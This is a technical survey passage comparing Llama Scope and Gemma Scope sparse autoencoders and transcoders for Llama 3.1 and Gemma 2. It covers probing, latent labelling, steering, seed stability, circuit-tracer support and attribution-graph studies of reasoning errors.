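On Gemma 2 9B, with SAEs from layer 20 and up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. SAE probes also gave no meaningful benefit when the team cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class rare or flipped some of the labels. On eight datasets with altered test examples, plain logistic regression usually generalised better. One latent identified the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the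 team translated the prompts into French, because it didn't activate on the French phrase.

In an appendix, the team repeated the experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, using a 128K Llama Scope SAE at layer 16. SAE probes again failed to beat the baselines with normal data, scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. The team reported these results as plots and noted that the Llama SAE did unusually well on a few tasks, a pattern it hadn't seen with Gemma. It skipped the tests on altered examples because of the extra work.

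Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether reading only the last token had put SAEs at a disadvantage. On Gemma, pooling latents across all tokens raised the share of datasets on which SAE probes beat the baselines from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baselines still read only the last token. When the baselines could pool tokens too, the share fell to 8.7%. Probing may also be a poor test of SAEs, since even perfect latents might offer only a small advantage over a linear probe.

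The negative result is fairly convincing for both families because the team compared each SAE with classifiers that used the same model's activations. But it doesn't show which suite is better. The team had found that more active latents made better probes, so it used the Gemma SAEs with the highest L0 at each width. Llama Scope SAEs were available only at an L0 of about 55, so a direct comparison of the scores would have favoured Gemma Scope.

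### Automatic labels for Llama and Gemma latents

EleutherAI's labelling study comes closer to a direct comparison, and the Llama SAEs scored higher in it. Paulo and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Gemma 2 9B, but an appendix also gives label scores for EleutherAI's widest Llama 3.1 8B SAEs. The figures below are median accuracies.

| What the labels described | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
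| Llama 3.1 8B, residual stream, 262,144 latents | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP output, 262,144 latents | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 2 9B, residual stream, 131,072 latents | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,384 latents | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 32 most active neurons per token | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 most active neurons per token | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Untrained TopK SAE | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Random labels | 0.51 | 0.51 |

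The test text favored the Llama SAEs because it came from RedPajama v2, the corpus EleutherAI had trained them on. In 256-token passages from RedPajama v2, 30% of the wider Gemma SAE's latents activated no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens, and 15% never activated. On the Pile, which is closer to Gemma Scope's training text, these shares fell to 15% and 1%. Median detection accuracy for Gemma rose from 0.74 to 0.76.

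The Llama SAEs were also twice as wide. On Gemma, three doublings of width, from 16,384 to 131,072 latents, added 0.04 to the detection score, so another doubling might add about 0.01. Together, the two corrections would shrink the residual-stream gap from 0.09 to about 0.06. Differences in layers could explain some of the rest, because EleutherAI's Llama SAEs come only from layers 23 and 29 of 32, while the Gemma results include the earliest layers, whose labels scored below the others.

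Llama's neurons scored lower than Gemma's, which suggests that the Llama SAEs' advantage didn't arise simply because Llama's activity is easier to describe. This is modest evidence that EleutherAI's SAEs were good at producing latents that are easy to label. The 75th-percentile scores were the same for both residual-stream SAEs (0.86 for fuzzing and 0.85 for detection), so the Llama advantage lay mostly among latents with middling scores. The comparison didn't include Llama Scope, so these findings don't apply to it.

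Labels that work on ordinary English may fail on other text, as the "living room" latent's label did. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) examined how well labels hold up across languages, scripts and rewordings. It mainly studied the newer Gemma 3 27B with DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, and a replication with Llama Scope showed the same qualitative pattern.

### Latents for known and unknown entities

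In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that indicate whether a model recognises a name. They asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They then searched every layer for latents that were active much more often on known entities than on unknown ones, or the reverse, across all four types.

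They repeated the search on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope, and the best latents again came from the middle layers. They also tested the top latents on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. Finally, they measured how steering with each latent changed later layers' attention to the entity's name, using ten random latents for comparison.

| Test of the top latent | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
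|---|---|---|---|
| "Known" latent active on new songs | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
| "Unknown" latent active on new songs | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| "Unknown" latent active on ordinary web tokens | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2.6% |
| "Known" latent raises attention more than a random latent | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| "Unknown" latent lowers attention more than a random latent | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Llama's "unknown" latent detected the most new songs, but it was the least selective. It was active about 29 times as often on new songs as on ordinary tokens, compared with 61 times for Gemma 2 9B and 106 times for Gemma 2 2B. The attention results don't favour one family either. Gemma 2 9B's top "unknown" latent nearly failed its test, although the second-best one passed 9 of 10 comparisons.

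The team also tried to change whether the models' chat versions refused to answer. On Gemma 2 2B, strengthening the "unknown" latent made the model refuse almost every question about unknown entities. The effect was weaker on Gemma 2 9B and Llama. Llama already refused most of these questions, so Ferrando and colleagues also asked it about known entities. Strengthening the "unknown" latent increased refusals, and editing the weights so the model couldn't write in that direction reduced them.

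However, strengthening Llama's "known" latent did not reduce refusals. This is the clearest failure in the replication, but the same intervention had only a slight effect on Gemma 2 2B. Llama's chat training may have made refusal harder to override, or Llama Scope may have lacked a suitable latent, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Steering several models on one task

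More recently, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reported main results with SAEs from both families in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*. They gave models a passage that contradicted what the models had learned in training, and tried to make them answer from the passage. They used residual-stream SAEs with 131,072 latents from Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and EleutherAI's first Llama 3 8B release.

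The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the passage. STA and SPARE are existing methods that steer many latents at once. Contrastive decoding adjusts the output probabilities and uses no SAE.

| Dataset and method | Llama 3 8B, EleutherAI | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama Scope | Gemma 2 9B, Gemma Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap, no steering | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| NQ-Swap, prompting | 22.8 | 16.0 | 13.7 |
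| NQ-Swap, contrastive decoding | 8.2 | 14.7 | 11.5 |
| NQ-Swap, STA | 61.2 | 24.0 | 31.7 |
| NQ-Swap, SPARE | 68.8 | 48.8 | 69.5 |
| Macnoise, prompting | 9.8 | 15.5 | 7.5 |
| Macnoise, contrastive decoding | 16.8 | 14.8 | 17.0 |
| Macnoise, STA | 47.2 | 38.3 | 14.8 |

The team's own method steers fewer latents. It strengthens each candidate latent separately, records which other latents become more active, and keeps the ones that many candidates activate. It did best on every model and dataset, beating the best method that steers many latents by an average of 18%. So SAEs beat simple alternatives in both families in this steering test, unlike in probing.

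Zhang and colleagues found that SAE methods did worse on NQ-Swap with Llama 3.1. Steering single latents showed the same decline, and they concluded that the methods depend on the quality of the SAEs. That may be right, but the ranking of the two suites changes with the dataset. With STA, Gemma Scope beat Llama Scope on NQ-Swap but lost to it by more than 23 points on Macnoise, whereas a generally poor suite should do badly on both.

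The two Llama columns are more informative, because Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same architecture and size. EleutherAI's SAEs outscored Llama Scope in all three SAE rows, by 9 to 37 points. This suggests that Llama Scope is weaker at this task, but it isn't conclusive, because Meta trained the two models differently. The test sets also differed, since the team gave each model only questions on which that model had ignored the passage.

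*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) uses Llama as the main model and Gemma 2 9B instruct as the check, the reverse of the usual roles. On Gemma, its method for choosing latents beat a plain prompt in five of seven modes, with SAEs at layers 20 and 31. The Llama and Gemma scores aren't comparable, because the paper counts a result only if its format score is at least 4.5 for Llama or 4.9 for Gemma. The steering strengths are also on different scales, according to the paper.

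*Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured one reason for this. The decoder columns of 40 Llama Scope latents ranged in length from 0.87 to 2.14, while those of 14 Gemma Scope latents all had length 1. Adding 10 times a column to the activation vector would therefore move it 10 units in Gemma, but 8.7 to 21.4 units in Llama. The variation is odd because OpenMOSS's conversion to JumpReLU should have given every column length 1. It is therefore safer to check the lengths in the Llama Scope files before using them for steering.

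Studies of refusal have a similar problem with baselines. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested both suites in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* and found that their conclusion about SAEs depended on how they matched the strength and location of the competing method.

### The model and the suite change together

In all these comparisons, switching from Llama Scope to Gemma Scope also means switching the language model. If $m$ is the model's contribution to a score and $s$ the suite's, the gap between the families is

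$$y_{\text{Llama}} - y_{\text{Gemma}} = (m_{\text{Llama}} - m_{\text{Gemma}}) + (s_{\text{Llama}} - s_{\text{Gemma}}) + \text{chance}$$

Measuring only the left-hand side doesn't show how much of it comes from each bracket. Researchers also can't swap the suites between models, because a Llama Scope SAE takes vectors with 4,096 entries and Gemma 2 9B produces vectors with 3,584.

The underlying model can make a large difference to an SAE's results. *When Safety Speaks a Language* reports on SAEs that its team trained for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, apparently with one recipe. On held-out text from the training mixture, the Llama SAEs explained 77.6% of the variance and the Qwen SAEs 86.8%, averaged over layers. The Llama SAEs did worse even though they used slightly more latents per token (68.9 against 64.6). If two groups had published these SAEs separately, readers could easily have mistaken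 the nine-point gap for a difference in skill.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs on one model, Gemma 2 2B, and found no statistically significant improvement in probing from older designs to newer ones. The choice between TopK and JumpReLU is therefore unlikely to explain a large gap in probing scores, though this result covers only one task.

Studies often introduce further differences between the SAEs they compare. For example, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) used Llama Scope SAEs with 32K latents and Gemma Scope SAEs with 16K. Software can also cause differences in results. Luo and colleagues found that SAELens, a popular library for loading SAEs, didn't automatically apply Llama Scope's activation scaling or thresholds in the version they used. Without those steps, the latents were meaningless. The team wrote its own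 loading code, but another group could omit them by mistake and blame OpenMOSS for the results.

### How much two dictionaries differ by chance

Two SAEs can differ a great deal even when the model, data and recipe are identical. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the average similarity, once for the encoder and once for the decoder. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings agreed and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

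SAEs trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their 131,072 latents, leaving about 92,000 without a close counterpart. Smaller SAEs trained on Pythia 160M shared 42%. Even among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in each appeared in none of the others.

Many of the unshared latents were meaningful. One Pythia latent activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. The closest available match in the second SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and activated on fragments inside longer words. A researcher who had only the second SAE might have concluded that Pythia didn't represent such citations.

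Wider SAEs and larger values of $K$ reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at equal sparsity. OpenMOSS and EleutherAI both trained their Llama SAEs with TopK, so this difference is relevant to most public Llama releases.

There is no matching figure for Gemma Scope. DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that it had started every Gemma Scope SAE from the same seed. Outside researchers therefore can't measure seed dependence from the published files. Similar latents in SAEs for neighbouring layers may also partly reflect this shared starting point.

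The instability may be less serious than it appears from the 30% figure. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in a new training run. The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface forms of words. In artificial data, autoencoders trained with different seeds recovered the same small subspace but divided it into different latents.

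Chance variation between training runs is a bigger problem for studies that rely on one or a few latents than for averages over hundreds. EleutherAI's median label scores would probably change little with a new seed. Llama's ineffective "known entity" latent is harder to interpret, because another training run with the same recipe might have produced a better one. Chanin's estimates of the smallest reliable benchmark gaps don't account for this variation, because they came from scoring one SAE repeatedly without retraining it.

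### Separating the model from the suite

Researchers could separate the effect of SAE training from the effect of the model by training SAEs with one reference recipe on both models and comparing each published suite with the reference SAE for its own model. Suppose Llama Scope scores 0.70 on some task and its reference SAE scores 0.65, while Gemma Scope scores 0.75 and its reference scores 0.74. Llama Scope improves on its reference by 0.05 and Gemma Scope by only 0.01. Gemma Scope's lead of 0.05 would then come entirely from the model, because the two reference SAEs differ by 0.09.

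This assumes that the reference recipe suits both models equally well. Training autoencoders on both models with a second recipe would test that assumption. If one recipe does better on Llama and the other on Gemma, no single ranking of recipes holds for both models.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) already uses most of this design. It describes 90 SAEs with 16K latents each, covering five architectures at six sparsity levels on each of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B. Replacing Qwen with Llama 3.1 8B would give the missing comparison, although the published suites would still need testing alongside the new SAEs.

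The training text, number of training tokens, expansion factor and relative depth should be the same for both models, and L0 should be close. The match would still be imperfect because Llama and Gemma split text into tokens differently, so 50 latents per token may not be the same number per word in both. Each combination also needs several seeds to show how much the scores vary by chance.

A small version is feasible on one A100. Two models, two recipes and three seeds make 12 SAEs for one layer, which would take six days to train at the 12 hours per SAE that Korznikov and colleagues needed. The SAEs would get far less training than Gemma Scope's, but the amount would be the same for both models.

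## Transcoders and circuit tracing on Llama and Gemma

Most of the tests described so far cover one layer at a time. Circuit analysis follows a computation across many layers, and it works best with transcoders. Llama has more of these than Gemma because Meta has since released a second full set for an 8B model, in addition to Llama Scope's. But the main open tool for circuit analysis, the Python library circuit-tracer, initially supported Gemma 2 2B and the smallest Llama model, and it didn't support any transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B until 2026.

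### Why circuit analysis favours transcoders

Suppose a researcher finds an interesting SAE latent just after an MLP and wants to know which latents before the MLP drive it. The route between them runs through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinear response. If $z$ is the earlier latent's value, $z'$ the later one's and $\mathbf{y}$ the MLP's output, the usual estimate of the influence is

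$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial \mathbf{y}}\,\frac{\partial \mathbf{y}}{\partial z}$$

The last factor varies by prompt because it depends on how active each neuron is. Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with a latent for Polish surnames. An experiment on one prompt might show that this latent drives the later latent, but it wouldn't show whether a latent for English surnames would do the same on another prompt, or whether the Polish-surname latent sometimes fires with no effect.

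With transcoders, the link between two latents is a fixed dot product. If the dot product is 0.5, the earlier latent adds 1.5 to the later latent's score on a prompt where its value is 3, and 0.5 where its value is 1. Transcoder latents were no harder to interpret than SAE latents in a blind comparison on Pythia 410M. Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 transcoder latents interpretable, against 38 of 50 from an SAE on the MLP's input.

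Attention complicates matters because it moves information between tokens. The contribution of token $s$, through one attention head, to a later latent at token $t$ is

$$\alpha_{ts}\,\big(W_{OV}^{\top}\,\mathbf{e}\big)\cdot\mathbf{x}_s$$

Here $\alpha_{ts}$ is how strongly the head attends from $t$ to $s$, $W_{OV}$ is a fixed matrix that maps the head's input to its output, $\mathbf{e}$ is the later latent's encoder row, and $\mathbf{x}_s$ is the residual stream at token $s$. Only $\alpha_{ts}$ depends on the prompt in a complicated way. If the researcher fixes it at its value on this prompt, the expression is linear in $\mathbf{x}_s$. Since $\mathbf{x}_s$ is a sum of earlier outputs, the researcher can continue tracing backwards through them.

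The drawback is that the result shows what a head moved but not why it attended to that token. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which presents a library for training cross-layer transcoders, identifies this as a gap to fill. OpenMOSS addresses the same gap with a sparse replacement for attention in its Qwen suite.

### Building and pruning an attribution graph

An attribution graph applies these formulas to every pair of active latents on one prompt. The general formula for the influence of latent $i$ on latent $j$ is

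$$a_{i \to j} = z_i\,\big(\mathbf{e}_j^{\top} J\,\mathbf{d}_i\big)$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the first latent's decoder column and $J$ describes how a change in the MLP output where $i$ writes alters the MLP input where $j$ reads. To calculate $J$, the software freezes the attention patterns and other nonlinear parts of the model at their values for this prompt. The construction has four steps:

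1. Run the model on the prompt and record which latents are active at each layer and token. The difference between each transcoder's output and the real MLP's output becomes an "error node", so the graph still accounts for everything the model did.
2. Choose the outputs to explain. According to PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, which documents a packaged fork of circuit-tracer, the default is to take the most probable next tokens until they cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of 10.
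3. Work backwards from those outputs, calculating the influence of each latent, error node and input token on the nodes that follow it. The default limit is 7,500 latents.
4. Prune. The software ranks nodes by their total influence on the output, direct and indirect, and keeps the strongest until they account for 80% of it. It then keeps the strongest edges up to 98%.

If five nodes had 40%, 25%, 18%, 10% and 7% of the influence, pruning would keep the first three, which together have 83%. Dunefsky and colleagues' original method was greedier, keeping only the strongest contributors to a latent and then repeating the search for each of those.

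Even a pruned graph can have hundreds of nodes, so users group related latents by hand. Because a graph with frozen attention describes only small changes around one prompt, users also test it by setting a latent to a chosen value and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

Poor transcoders produce graphs dominated by error nodes, which don't help explain the model's output. The replacement score is the fraction of influence that reaches the output through latents rather than error nodes.

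### The public transcoders

| Transcoders | Model | Latents per layer | Support in circuit-tracer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B base | 16,384 | From launch |
| Skip transcoders | Gemma 2 2B base | 131,072 | Not listed |
| Cross-layer, two sizes | Gemma 2 2B base | 16,384 or about 98,000 | From version 0.2.0 |
| Skip transcoders | Llama 3.2 1B base | 131,072 | From launch |
| Cross-layer | Llama 3.2 1B base | 32,768 | From version 0.2.0 |
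| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B base | 32,768 and 131,072 | Not listed |
| Meta (FAIR) | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 131,072 | Added in 2026 |

Gemma Scope's transcoders are the most convenient in the table but not clearly the best, because their delta loss is higher than that of DeepMind's MLP SAEs. They are also narrow, with fewer than two latents for each of the 9,216 neurons in a Gemma 2 2B MLP, compared with about nine per neuron in OpenMOSS's wider set.

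The skip transcoders in the table use a design from EleutherAI and were released with little documentation by a Hugging Face account called mntss. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that neither the Llama nor the Gemma release stated its activation function. When they tested both candidates on the Llama set, TopK left 15% of the variance unexplained and ReLU left 99%, so TopK was evidently right. They assumed that the Gemma set also used TopK.

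Cross-layer transcoders deal with a common annoyance in attribution graphs, where a concept that persists through ten layers shows up as ten nearly identical latents. One cross-layer latent can replace all ten. The approximate output of the MLP at layer $\ell'$ is

$$\hat{\mathbf{m}}_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell \to \ell'}\,\mathbf{z}_{\ell} + \mathbf{b}^{\ell'}$$

with a separate decoder for every pair of layers. This gets expensive quickly. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers, so its transcoder needs 16 encoders and 136 decoders. At 32,768 latents per layer, that is about 10 billion weights, roughly eight times as many as the model has.

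A well-equipped academic group can still train a cross-layer transcoder. Draye and colleagues trained one for Llama 3.2 1B, with 65,536 latents per layer, on 300 million tokens. Training took 17 hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors, and compression cut the saved activations from about 20 terabytes to around 4. They report that their transcoders for GPT-2 and this Llama model explain roughly 70–80% of the variance, with a replacement score of 0.8. EleutherAI also has an open trainer for cross-layer TopK transcoders, which generates activations during training.

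### What circuit-tracer supports

When Anthropic announced the library, its Fellows programme and Decode Research had already used it to study multi-step reasoning and multilingual representations in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Neuronpedia at first generated graphs on demand only for Gemma 2 2B, using Gemma Scope's transcoders. Users of other models, including Llama 3.2 1B, had to make graphs on their own machines and upload them.

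Version 0.2.0 of the library added support for cross-layer transcoders, and Neuronpedia announced open ones for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma. The later list from PyPI also includes five Qwen 3 models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, and Gemma 3 from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, but not Llama Scope. Neuronpedia (2026) then reported that Michael Hanna, one of the library's two lead authors, had added support for Meta's TopK transcoders.

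A newcomer would find Gemma 2 2B easier to start with. Its tutorial runs on Google Colab's free processors, which have 15 GB of memory, but the Llama 3.2 1B demonstration needs the user's own hardware. Llama is the smaller model, but its transcoders are wider, which probably explains the difference. At 16-bit precision, the encoders and decoders take up about 17 GB for Llama and about 4 GB for Gemma. Llama's wider transcoders might give better graphs, however.

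### Meta's study of reasoning errors

The most ambitious circuit study on either family is *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov et al., 2026), which examined whether attribution graphs look different when a model makes a mistake. The researchers, most of whom worked at Meta in FAIR or Superintelligence Labs, chose Llama 3.1 8B Instruct because it reliably writes out its reasoning in steps.

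They trained their own transcoder for each of the 32 MLPs, with 131,072 latents and $K=128$, on 10 billion tokens of RedPajama v2, using 32 Nvidia H200 GPUs. They discarded the activations on the first token of each text because they made training unstable. The main text describes the transcoders' target as the MLP's output, but the appendix describes it as the residual stream after the MLP, so anyone who reuses the files should check which one the transcoders predict.

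The reasoning steps came from three sets of problems: Boolean expressions such as "(True or False) and True", arithmetic with single-digit numbers, and GSM8K, which contains school maths word problems. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, judged whether each step was correct. For the Boolean and arithmetic sets, the team also checked the steps with a program and kept only the labels where both methods agreed. The team dropped every step after the first wrong one in each solution, because a later step can be correct arithmetic on a wrong number.

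For each step, the team built an attribution graph at the last token and pruned it to 80% of the influence. It then reduced the graph to a list of numbers:

- overall measures, such as the number of active latents and the model's uncertainty about the next token
- the strength and influence of individual latents, and how many were active in each layer
- the shape of the graph, such as its density and the length of the shortest path from prompt to output

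A standard classifier (gradient-boosted decision trees) learned from these numbers to tell wrong steps from correct ones. The table compares this classifier with the best of ten simpler methods. AUROC is the same measure as AUC, here multiplied by 100, so a score of 50 is chance. The false alarm rate is the share of correct steps a method flags when it is set to catch 95% of the wrong ones.

| Problems | Steps that are wrong | AUROC, graphs | AUROC, best baseline | False alarms, graphs | False alarms, best baseline |
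|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.2% | 75.87 | 58.81 | 79% | 88% |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 92.47 | 76.45 | 37% | 63% |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 70.17 | 62.55 | 80% | 86% |

The classifier's ranking of arithmetic steps is impressive, but the method isn't close to being a usable error detector. Among 10,000 arithmetic steps, about 120 would be wrong. The classifier would catch 114 of them but also flag about 3,660 correct ones. Zhao and colleagues present the method as a scientific instrument and say it takes far too much computation to run as a routine check.

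Some of the margin may come from weak baselines. Two probes trained on the model's raw activations scored 53–56 on all three sets. On the Boolean and GSM8K problems, they did best at the token embeddings, before the model has computed anything, so they had evidently learned very little. A plain logistic regression on the graph measurements still scored 89.5 on arithmetic, so the choice of classifier doesn't explain the margin.

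It is also unclear whether the classifier detects traces of a faulty computation, as Zhao and colleagues believe. When they built the graph at the end of the *previous* step, before the model had made the error, the AUROC on GSM8K was 70.32, about the same as with the original graph. On arithmetic it fell from 92.47 to 85.95, still well above the baselines. Part of the signal may therefore reflect a hard problem or a model that is already confused, rather than an error in a particular step. The GSM8K labels are also noisy, because they came from the Llama judge alone, which agreed with human annotators on 84% of a sample from the other two sets.

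The signs of error didn't transfer well between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.04 on GSM8K, below the best baseline, and one trained on GSM8K scored 45.77 on Boolean problems, worse than guessing. A classifier trained on all three sets did about as well as the specialised ones on arithmetic and GSM8K, but worse on Boolean problems. So the classifier had learned several task-specific patterns, and there's no evidence yet of a general sign of bad reasoning.

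Two interventions suggest that individual latents can cause errors. Given (7*((5+9)+7)), the model added 5 and 9 correctly but multiplied 7 by 14 too early. The team traced this to an unusually active last-layer latent associated with multiplication. When they set it to zero, the model added 14 and 7 first and reached the right answer, 147. In the other, strengthening a multiplication latent corrected a misread minus sign. These are good demonstrations, but without a success rate over many errors they don't show how often such a repair would work.

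The paper doesn't mention Llama Scope, so it gives no reason for training new transcoders, which takes considerable compute. One likely reason is that Llama Scope's transcoders are for the base model, and OpenMOSS had tested only its residual-stream SAEs on the instruct model. Zhao and colleagues also built their graphs with circuit-tracer, a library that didn't list Llama Scope.

The study's results also bear on the choice between web text and chat data. Zhao and colleagues trained a second version of their transcoders further on LMSYS-Chat-1M, including the special tokens that mark turns. The AUROC rose by about two points on GSM8K, fell by one on arithmetic and hardly changed on Boolean problems. Goodfire preferred chat data for steering, but that preference doesn't seem to extend to this task.

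### Many latents are copies of neurons

The case for transcoders rests on the belief that neurons are too muddled to study directly. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested that belief on 13 public transcoders for Llama, Gemma and Qwen models and found that many latents closely match single neurons. Shabalin also co-wrote the EleutherAI paper on skip transcoders, and Piotrowski is the other lead author of circuit-tracer, so neither is hostile to the method.

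To compare a latent with a neuron, they needed to know what input direction the neuron responds to. In Llama and Gemma, each neuron takes two readings of its input, $g = \mathbf{w}_{\text{gate}}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ and $u = \mathbf{w}_{\text{up}}\cdot\mathbf{x}$, and outputs $a = \sigma(g)\,u$. When the neuron is strongly active, $\sigma(g)$ is close to $g$, so

$$\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\,a \approx u\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{gate}} + g\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{up}}$$

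If $g$ and $u$ are similar in magnitude, this points along $\mathbf{w}_{\text{up}} + \mathbf{w}_{\text{gate}}$ when $u$ is positive and along $\mathbf{w}_{\text{up}} - \mathbf{w}_{\text{gate}}$ when $u$ is negative. Each neuron therefore behaves like two latents, one for each sign of $u$. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted a transcoder latent as a neuron copy if its encoder and decoder both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 with those of the same neuron.

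The figures below are for a layer two-thirds of the way through each model. The last two rows come from DeepMind's newer Gemma Scope 2 and are included for comparison.

| Model and transcoder | Latents per layer | L0 | Copies among all latents | Copies among active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama Scope | 32,768 | 52 | 39.4% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama Scope | 131,072 | 53 | 16.2% | 59.2% |
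| Llama 3.2 1B, skip | 131,072 | 32 | 11.7% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, cross-layer | 32,768 | 7 | 13.0% | 38.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, cross-layer | 16,384 | 9 | 28.7% | 49.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B, Gemma Scope 2 | 262,144 | 47 | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B, Gemma Scope 2 | 262,144 | 41 | 37.1% | 82.8% |

The share of copies among all latents mostly reflects width. An MLP in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, so there are only 28,672 signed directions to copy. Llama Scope's narrow transcoder has about 13,000 copies at this layer and the wide one about 21,000, but the wide one has many more latents of other kinds. The last column is more informative because copies activate much more often than other latents. In both families, copies make up about two-fifths to two-thirds of the latents active on a typical token at this depth, and more in the largest Gemma 3 model.

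The two families can't be ranked from the table. The closest comparison is between the cross-layer transcoders. Gemma's has the higher share of copies, but it is half as wide as Llama's and uses a different activation function. Gemma Scope's original transcoders for Gemma 2 2B weren't tested. In attribution graphs, copies made up 43–49% of the latents in the last third of Gemma 2 2B's layers and 38–39% in Llama 3.2 1B's, depending on how heavily the graph was pruned. The median replacement score was 0.66 for both.

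Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared single neurons with single transcoder latents on the 113 classification tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues had used for SAEs. The scores are mean AUCs at the best layer for each task.

| Model and transcoder | Best neuron | Best latent | Tasks won by neuron | Tasks won by latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama Scope 32K | 0.883 | 0.843 | 79 | 15 |
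| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama Scope 128K | 0.883 | 0.839 | 80 | 15 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, skip | 0.861 | 0.817 | 83 | 6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, skip | 0.872 | 0.802 | 87 | 8 |

Neurons scored highest in both families, and the transcoder trailed them by the most on Gemma 2 2B. The two skip transcoders have the same width, so comparing them is fairer than most of the other comparisons. They trail neurons by 0.044 on Llama and 0.070 on Gemma. Choosing the best layer by its test score inflates all these numbers, but it's hard to see why that would favour neurons. Llama Scope's extra width did not improve its results here.

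### Are the other latents real?

Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that most transcoder latents that don't copy neurons are unreliable, which would make the copying more than a minor inefficiency. Their evidence comes mainly from one layer of Gemma 3 4B, where they trained TopK transcoders of several widths, twice each with different random seeds. Even with a million latents, only about 22,000 reappeared in the second run, close to the layer's 20,480 signed neurons. Latents that weren't copies also tended to stay near their random starting directions.

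They then measured how well a transcoder reproduces the MLP's response to small changes in its input. The cosine similarity was about 0.3 for a complete Gemma Scope 2 transcoder, the same with only the neuron copies, and about 0.05 with only the other latents. Attribution graphs describe this kind of local response, so an edge between two latents that aren't neuron copies is more suspect.

JumpReLU transcoders complicate the argument because most of their stable latents were not neuron copies. At a width of 262,144, about 67,000 latents reappeared with a new seed, but only about 13,000 latents were neuron copies. Shabalin and Piotrowski leave open what the other stable latents are. DeepMind trains with JumpReLU, while OpenMOSS and Meta trained their Llama transcoders with TopK, so the doubts about stability may apply more strongly to the Llama sets. Nobody has retrained either suite's transcoders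 to find out.

Transcoders also find some things that neurons don't. For 1,500 common word pairs such as "social security", the team chose the latent and the neuron in Gemma 3 4B that best detected each pair, then looked at the text that activated each most strongly. That text contained the pair for 75.6% of the Gemma Scope 2 latents and essentially none of the neurons. Latents that copy neurons can be useful too. In the same model, they activated about a third as often as the neurons they matched, so a copy may isolate one of a neuron's several meanings.

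In another comparison, Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced each MLP with its most active neurons plus a trained linear correction. This kept the model's predictions closer to the original than transcoders did, although the neurons reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. The result is weaker evidence for neurons than it seems, because the correction was trained partly to match the original predictions, whereas a transcoder is usually trained only to match the MLP's output. A transcoder with the same extra training might have matched the predictions as closely.

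The most direct test on Llama concerns addition, which earlier researchers had traced in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in the MLP at layer 18. Switching them off cuts accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 latents in Llama Scope's 128K transcoder that write to the same part of the output. Of these, 63 closely matched neurons, and 24 matched them only loosely.

| Latents removed | Addition accuracy |
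|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 24 loose matches | No noticeable change |
| The 63 close matches | 75.2% |
| All 87 | 30.6% |

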